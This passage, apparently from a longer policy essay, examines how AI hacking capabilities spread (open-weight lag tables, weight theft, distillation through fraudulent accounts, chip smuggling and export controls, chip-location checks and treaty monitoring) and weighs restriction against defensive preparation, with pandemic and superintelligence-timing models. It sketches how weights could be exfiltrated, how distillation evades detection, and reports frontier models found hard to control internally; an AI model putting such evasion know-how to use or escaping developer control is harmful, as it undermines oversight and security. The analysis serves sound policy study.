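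Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and said it would give selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. On 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12 per cent of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

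The measured lag depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several hacking benchmarks into one index and finds a longer lag than CAISI does.

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | What they compared it with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
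| CAISI, as The Straits Times reports | GLM-5.3 | Leading American models | About 4 months |
| Barry, index of hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6–7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 months from one launch to the other |

The last row probably makes the lag look too short. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and Mythos Preview's score was still slightly higher. GLM-5.3 was also weaker at long attacks. The security company Irregular found that it completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Overall, restriction kept Mythos's most distinctive skill out of general circulation for roughly four to six months.

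Even if the lag between models stays constant, the difference in their abilities can grow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. Defenders with the best models therefore keep an advantage, even though any particular capability reaches everyone within months.

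### How a capability spreads

Another company with the necessary researchers, data, money and computing power can develop the same capability without anything from the original developer. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. All of them learned from the Mythos announcement that such a model was possible, much as every government learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was. Companies can slow rivals by keeping their methods secret, and governments can slow them by restricting their access to chips, but stopping them would require an agreement.

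Theft is faster, because weights are a computer file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, an intruder could copy it in a little over two hours. If the company limited the outgoing connection from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same copy would take about three months, which gives guards more time to notice. Such a limit is difficult because those machines also have to send answers to millions of customers. In 2024 researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and breaking into the building, so a slow connection would protect against only some of them. A thief who steals only a partner's password can use the model but doesn't get the weights, and the company can still lock them out.

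A rival can also learn from a model through distillation, in which it asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages only about 700 exchanges per account, which is hard to distinguish from a busy programmer's use. To make distillation harder, companies can verify customers' identities, look for accounts that behave alike, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning. Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploits than expected from its general ability, as The Decoder's headline proposes. One possible reason is that publicly sold models refuse to write exploits, so imitators have few examples to copy.

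Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities more completely than any other form of release. Only one developer needs to publish them, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If seven developers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of withholding a dangerous model, the chance that all seven would withhold it would be only 21 per cent.

Nobody can recall published weights. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it stopped working for everyone, because every customer had been using it through computers that Anthropic controlled. Someone who downloads a model runs it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor it, ban the user, install a better safeguard or switch it off. A developer could delete the original file, and a court could order websites to remove it, but people could still keep and share their copies. An open-weight model's built-in safeguards also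 don't reliably survive when people modify the model. AISI concludes that publishing a model with dangerous hacking skills creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

Despite this, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models reportedly covers some closed models but not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. American rules would have limited force over Z.ai anyway, because it is a Chinese company.

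### Computer chips as a choke point

If software spreads this easily, hardware may be the best place to contain AI. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory that comes mostly from three companies in South Korea and the United States.

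In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their own chip-making equipment the following year. The chip controls have since changed repeatedly. In December 2025, for instance, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

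Smugglers have evaded US export controls on AI chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would let the US government regulate such rentals too.

Like enriched uranium, chips are hard to make, come from a few factories, and can be counted by inspectors. But ordinary businesses want the same chips as developers of dangerous models, whereas power stations don't need weapons-grade uranium. Chips can also be reused to train other models, unlike the uranium in a bomb, which is used up.

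The progress of Chinese developers suggests that chip controls delay rivals without stopping them. The United States put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu, and 19 months later the company launched GLM-5.3. Chinese developers might lag even less without the controls, but nobody can tell how much of the lag is due to chips.

The rapid fall in the cost of AI weakens the choke point, since a project that now needs a large data center might soon need only a small one. Using a finished model is cheaper still. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. Controls on large chip purchases can't stop an individual from using a published model, but chips still limit how many copies an attacker can run at once, which could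 matter a great deal in a large campaign.

### Counting chips

Chip controls work better if the authorities know where the chips are. One proposal is to have each chip answer a coded message from a trusted server and to measure the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. A smuggler can delay a chip's response to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, because no signal can travel faster than light. The method therefore works well for confirming that a chip is still where its owner says it is, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is doing.

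To help inspectors detect forbidden training runs, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. An inspector would read the records of some randomly chosen chips, ask the owner to show which training run had produced them, and repeat small parts of that run to check the answer. If a country secretly used 10,000 of its million chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of missing all of the secret ones. It is encouraging that so few chips need to be examined, but the method assumes that nobody has tampered with the records and that all million chips are on the inspector's list. Iraq's secret enrichment programme was not on inspectors' lists.

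The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a treaty that relies on this kind of monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would monitor every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law.

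A rough calculation shows why the first limit is so low. An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such clusters working together perfectly would need only 18 days. The treaty therefore depends on finding nearly all the chips, including those that companies sold before there was a register.

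The treaty's limit on training would also become less effective as methods improved, as California's threshold already has. To prevent this, the treaty also bans some AI research. A research ban is much harder to verify than a count of chips, because the research could be two people thinking at a whiteboard. The ban would also show clever people which research to pursue, as would Bostrom's imaginary ban on nuclear physics.

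### The dispute over restricting models

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for treating AI like other technologies of mass destruction. Governments have kept nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from most terrorists, and rival states cooperated on this even during the Cold War because none of them wanted terrorists to have such weapons. The paper proposes applying the same policy to AI by tracking high-end chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models that companies offer to the public. It also suggests that exported chips could stop working if moved to an unauthorized place.

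This policy requires only that the United States and China each want to keep the technology from terrorists, not that they trust each other about their own models. It also targets the groups that are easiest to stop, since a terrorist group is much less likely than a state to be able to train a leading model. The policy's weak point is published weights, which would give such a group a finished model. This limits the comparison with nuclear weapons, because several companies give away model weights, with four to seven months' notice for enforcers before each release, whereas companies don't give away enriched uranium.

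The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that restriction mainly hampers defenders. The effects of the June directive support this view. According to Anthropic, the behavior that alarmed the government was routine defensive work, and the shutdown took the models away from organizations using them to protect their software. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the loss to allied countries' cyber capabilities. Criminals could ignore the directive and use another model.

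Open-weight models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to help it win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the AI safety group SaferAI calls this overstated. He told The Next Web that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

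Schneier's argument is weaker against Project Glasswing than against the directive, because Glasswing gave defenders the model first. Its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before Anthropic judged that similar models had arrived. Most of those left out were small defenders, who had neither the model nor any say in who received it. In October Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, which should help some of these small defenders. A staged release seems worthwhile if the people who get early access maintain software that everyone else uses. A restriction that also excludes those maintainers achieves very little if attackers have another model of about the same strength.

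The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, has warned that restriction also concentrates power. Somebody has to decide who may use the model. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, several of which are among the largest companies in the world, and in June the Commerce Department attached its own list of approved organizations to Lutnick's letter. OpenAI gave the government the names of its partners before releasing GPT-5.6. A company on such a list gets a better tool than its competitors, so an official who controls the list can reward friends and punish critics.

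Secrecy increases the risk of favoritism. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear technical standards and the same rules for every company. Such a process would make favoritism easier to see and challenge in court. It would still limit the most capable systems to a few people or organizations, as any effective restriction must.

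### Keeping models inside the company

A company can go further than Glasswing and give no outsiders access to a model. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Their staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

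This would protect a model from some of the ways capabilities spread. Rivals couldn't query the model to distill it, and outsiders would have no customer accounts to steal. A company that didn't have to serve customers could also limit connections to the machines that hold the weights much more tightly.

Keeping a model internal does not stop other developers from building an equivalent. Open-weight developers have been four to seven months behind the models that companies release. If a company kept a model internal for a year and other developers kept their current pace, an open-weight equivalent could appear before any outside defender had used the original. Other developers might slow down without a public model to learn from, but nobody has measured by how much. Outside testers such as AISI might also lose their early warning of new capabilities, unless the company gave them access.

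Developers would also still use the models internally. They already use them to write code and help with research, so an internal model can speed up the building of the next one without the public knowing. The developer would have an advantage that no competitor or regulator could examine, which is a stronger form of the Stimson Center's worry. And if the danger is that the model itself is hard to control, it could do the most damage on the company's own network. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back instead.

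## Defence in place of containment, and the cost of delay

By restricting Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave defenders a few months to fix software, and the benefit depends on how they used that time. If they fix enough of it before everyone has such a model, these models will do much less harm, and nobody will have to control who uses them. Protective technology can close a vulnerability in this way even though the dangerous capability still exists.

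### Putting protection first

The principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Ideally the protection arrives first. If it can't, Bostrom wants the gap to be as short as possible, so that other measures or luck can get civilization through it. If a technology carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster each month until a defence is ready, the chance of disaster is 21 per cent over a two-year gap and 11 per cent over a one-year gap.

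Researchers often defend dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that a scientist whose work did not change the date of a discovery would be wasting time and money. If the work does change the date, even a month could matter.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralized, democratic or differential. He would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and secure software. Bostrom's general remedies require strong authorities, whereas Buterin prefers defences that work without anyone deciding who is trustworthy. But he doesn't rely on them completely, and in a 2025 follow-up he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available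 computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

Nielsen objects that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make protection profitable. Safety is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it. Suppose an air filter costs an employer $100 per worker, saves the employer $60 in sick leave, and saves $90 for other people the workers would have infected. The employer won't buy it, even though it is worth $150 to society. A subsidy of more than $40 would change the decision.

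Governments could also charge AI companies for the harm their models do, including models they have released openly, as Nielsen suggests. He wonders about an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax, but notes two complications: the same models may benefit the public, and some of the harm lies in the future. The second is serious for a technology that could devastate civilization, because nobody could collect the tax afterwards. Regulators would have to charge for the risk in advance, and the probability of a catastrophe is much harder to measure than carbon emissions.

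### When defence wins

Defence can replace containment if it is cheap enough for nearly everyone who needs it, quick enough to be in place before the attack, and general enough to work against attacks nobody has foreseen. Software, pandemics and nuclear weapons differ in all three respects.

| Danger | Cost of defence | Speed | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Copying a fix costs almost nothing, but installing it can be expensive | Days for well-run systems, years for neglected ones | Each fix closes one flaw, though one search can find many |
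| Pandemics | Moderate for masks and filters | Immediate if the equipment is already there; months for a new vaccine | Filters catch airborne germs whether or not anyone has seen them before |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, and an attacker can respond by building more missiles | Decades | Missile defence does nothing against a bomb in a lorry |

Better technology can help attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe make this argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), with the search for software flaws as one example. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find a share *x* of them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

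*usable flaws = 100 × x × (1 − x)*

If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has 9 to use that the defender has missed. At 50 per cent the number rises to 25, but at 90 per cent it is back to 9, and at 99 per cent it is about 1. AI that finds nearly every flaw could therefore make software safer even if criminals have the same AI. The years in between could be worse than either the past or the future. The calculation also assumes that defenders fix what they find and that their users install the fixes.

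### The PHP flaws

An emergency in October 2026 tested this hope. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. The fixes came out on 21 October.

The researchers needed secrecy only until the fixes were ready, a much easier task than Szilard's, but word still leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

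This is encouraging, because defenders found the flaws first and had a fix within five days of the first known attacks. It also supports Schneier's view that defenders need access to strong models. But a few quiet days are weak evidence that the danger had passed, because careful intruders try not to be noticed and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. If half of the remaining vulnerable sites installed the fix each week, about 6 per cent would still be vulnerable after four weeks. That could be a very large number of sites because the language is so common, and their owners would probably be the least able to notice a break-in.

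### A world resistant to pandemics

In *Envisioning a World Immune to Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2020), the researcher Carl Shulman describes how a rich society with better technology could protect itself from almost any germ. Cheap genetic sequencing would reveal new diseases early, and filters, sterilization and protective equipment would stop them from spreading. High-security laboratories already use such barriers to work with the most dangerous germs, and the barriers work even when a germ's biology is unknown.

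Defence against a contagious disease can succeed without being perfect, because an outbreak shrinks if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters prevented half of those infections and masks prevented half of the rest, each case would cause only 0.75 new ones. An outbreak that began with one person would infect four people on average, including the first. In the worst Type-1 cases, by contrast, police would have to intercept more than 99.999 per cent of attackers.

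The evidence on air filters is mixed. A high-efficiency filter removes at least 99.97 per cent of particles of the size hardest to catch. Conway Morris and colleagues (2022) tried portable filters on a covid ward at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge. They detected the virus in the air on all five days before they turned the filters on, none of the five days while the filters ran, and four of the five days afterwards. But when Brainard and colleagues reviewed 32 studies in late 2023, they found no strong evidence that treating the air prevented respiratory infections in everyday settings. Many people catch diseases at home or through close contact, where a filter in the office doesn't help. The world Shulman describes would need filters in far more places than anyone has tested.

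Early detection would make every other defence easier. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak two weeks sooner means facing about 25 times fewer cases. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage and look for anything growing quickly, without knowing in advance what they are looking for. However, Grimm and colleagues (2023) found that respiratory viruses such as the covid virus make up only a tiny fraction of that material, so detecting one early would require a lot of sequencing.

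Scientists respond quickly once a threat is obvious. Clancy cites research showing that about 5 per cent of new academic papers published after May 2020 concerned covid, and that the number of clinical trials was high even for such a deadly disease. The subject experts in the forecasting tournament he uses seem to expect protection to catch up eventually. He infers from their answers a 0.41 per cent chance each year between 2030 and 2050 that an engineered germ kills more than 1 per cent of humanity, falling to 0.13 per cent by 2100. But most of the covid research began after the virus had spread around the world, which would be too late for a much deadlier germ.

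Defence looks weakest against mirror bacteria, which might spread through soil, plants and animals without needing to pass from person to person.

### Using the time that delay buys

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that society should make better use of "adaptation buffers". A buffer is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. The cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so permanently keeping it from the public would take increasingly intrusive controls. Toner would instead accept that it will spread and use the buffer to prepare.

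A buffer is long enough only if the defence takes less time to deploy:

*time exposed = time needed to deploy the defence − length of the buffer*

Open-weight models have been about four to seven months behind the leading ones at hacking, which is plenty of time to install a fix for a website. But a hospital that needs five years to replace its old equipment would be exposed for more than four years. Fitting air filters in most of the world's buildings could take even longer. Restriction can lengthen the lag, but the extra months are wasted if defenders don't know which capability is coming.

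Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also favor preparation in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of a model that helps to write an email. It often can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so much of the protection has to come later, from email filters and the people who read the messages.

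Society can build resilience without having to predict which model, company or criminal will cause trouble. A hospital that can treat patients without its computers is safer whether they fail because of ransomware, a power cut or a faulty update. But the slow organizational change that Kapoor and his colleagues describe makes the danger worse if attackers adapt faster than institutions, as Papadatos warned about ransomware gangs and hospitals.

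### When there is no affordable defence

Bostrom accepts that protective technology can close some vulnerabilities but doubts that it can close all of them. He suggests that there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons. A shield that stopped 90 per cent of 1,550 warheads, the number New START allowed each side to deploy, would let 155 through. Such a shield could also make war more likely, because a country might strike first if it believed the shield could stop the few enemy missiles that survived.

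Disarmament, deterrence and control of fissile material therefore still provide most of the protection against nuclear weapons. They would fail if such weapons were easy to make. Cities would then have to spread out until no single explosion could do much harm, and so lose most of the benefits of density.

Attack could keep its advantage even at what Bostrom calls "technological maturity", when people can do nearly everything that is physically feasible. In that case, putting protection first would delay the disaster without preventing it. Nobody has shown that any technology gives attack such a lasting advantage, except perhaps nuclear weapons. But nobody has shown that every future weapon will have an affordable defence either, and success in defending against PHP flaws is weak evidence that explosive weapons can be defended against.

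### What a year without science would cost

Delay also deprives people of whatever the slowed technology would have given them. Clancy estimates this loss by asking what would happen if all science stopped for one year. The pause would postpone by a year what he calls the "time of perils", a period in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses, but it would also postpone better medicine and higher incomes.

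In his simplest version, a parent decides whether to pause science for the sake of a child and a grandchild, whose lifetimes each have a value of *U*. During the time of perils, everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying each year. The pause spares the family one year of this danger, which is worth 2*dU*. However, science takes so long to improve ordinary life that only the grandchild would have benefited from the lost year. Clancy estimates that it would have made the grandchild's life 0.125 per cent better through higher income and 0.261 per cent better through longer life. The parent should let science continue if

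*2d < 0.125% + 0.261%, or d < 0.19%*

The full model covers the whole world and adds population growth. It assumes that a discovery takes 74 years to benefit the average person, with 20 to become a technology and 54 to spread. It also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a useful guide. The table gives the results, and its last column compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

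| Assumption about the time of perils | Extra deaths per year, as a share of the population | Value of a dollar of science |
|---|---|---|
| It never comes | 0% | 331 |
| Generalist forecasters are right | 0.0021% | 326 |
| Subject experts are right | 0.0385% | 239 |
| Break-even | 0.1545% | 0 |

Clancy prefers a version with more realistic population growth, in which science is worth about 60 to 70 times the cash gift and the break-even point is slightly lower.

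Even the experts' forecast is below break-even, but the possibility of extinction makes the result much less secure. From the experts' answers, Clancy infers that the time of perils would bring a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 4,375. In his more realistic version, a pause would be worthwhile at that risk if humanity's long-term future is worth more than 95 years of everyone's present welfare. The generalists' answers imply a risk of about 1 in 625,000, which raises the threshold to about 19,000 years. Multiplying each threshold by its risk shows that, in the model, a year of science is worth roughly 8 to 11 days of the whole world's present welfare, a large benefit that a small risk to a long future can still easily outweigh.

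Clancy thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the experts are right. If they are, he sees a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that a pause would come too late, and another 50 per cent chance that faster science would reduce the risk by bringing protection sooner. Multiplying 25 per cent by 50 per cent twice leaves about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He calls such precision "a bit of a fiction" and acknowledges that the 6 per cent could still decide the matter if the losses were large enough. He advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

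Clancy calculates the harm from stopping all science, including the research that produces vaccines and filters. Differential technological development would slow only the dangerous part. Not making mirror bacteria for a year, for instance, would do far less harm than the pause he models. His result is therefore a strong argument against slowing science in general but a weak one against restricting a few technologies.

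### The bleeding world hypothesis

In a note to his 2019 paper, Bostrom describes the "bleeding world hypothesis", according to which delay is harmful in itself because the world is losing potential value at a significant rate. People die of old age who might have lived much longer with better technology, and others suffer from things that future technology could prevent. A natural disaster could also destroy civilization before it developed the means to protect itself. For someone who cares mainly about these losses, natural dangers could matter more than any black ball.

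About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, ordinary deaths reach 1.2 billion in less than 20 years. That is about 15 per cent of the world's population, the death toll in Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The comparison is incomplete, because new people are born and civilization continues through ordinary deaths, whereas suddenly losing 15 per cent of the population might wreck it. But it shows why someone who could prevent most ordinary deaths would consider a decade of delay a disaster.

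### Is risky AI worth it for people now alive?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom compares building such AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that death rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases average life expectancy if

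*(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Waiting may be even better if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with no discount for later years.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 95% |
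|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In this model, people should delay launch for as long as each extra year of safety research helps them more than that year's ordinary deaths hurt them. If the risk that launch kills everyone starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they should launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent. Waiting ten more years would cut it to about 6.5 per cent, but someone alive today would have roughly a 22 per cent chance of dying in that time, so the extra wait would leave people now alive worse off. It would also raise the chance that future generations exist by about 12 percentage points, which matters to anyone who counts their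 interests too.

The answer also depends on how people value a very long life. If they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, and safety research makes no progress, the advice at a 50 per cent risk changes from launching immediately to never launching. The advice changes back to launching immediately if life after a successful launch would be twice as good. People would also disagree, since those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose by launching early.

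In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. A long pause could also give people more time to make biological weapons with the help of near-superhuman AI, and it would delay safe superintelligence, which might help to defend against such weapons.

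In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, appalled by Bostrom's paper, objects that it postpones the question of future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work had made famous. He also doubts that people want what the paper's model assumes they want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of human extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the offer outright rather than name 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. And he thinks nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition the paper never mentions.

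Bostrom has partly answered the first objection. According to Futurism, he told *Wired* that he remains very concerned about extinction, but that the paper addresses a different question, which is what would be best for people now alive. The paper also states that its results aren't policy recommendations. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the 97 per cent figure can't justify a decision that affects everyone who might ever live. The objection about consent is harder to answer, though it also applies to a long pause, because some of the people who would die waiting might have chosen to take the risk.
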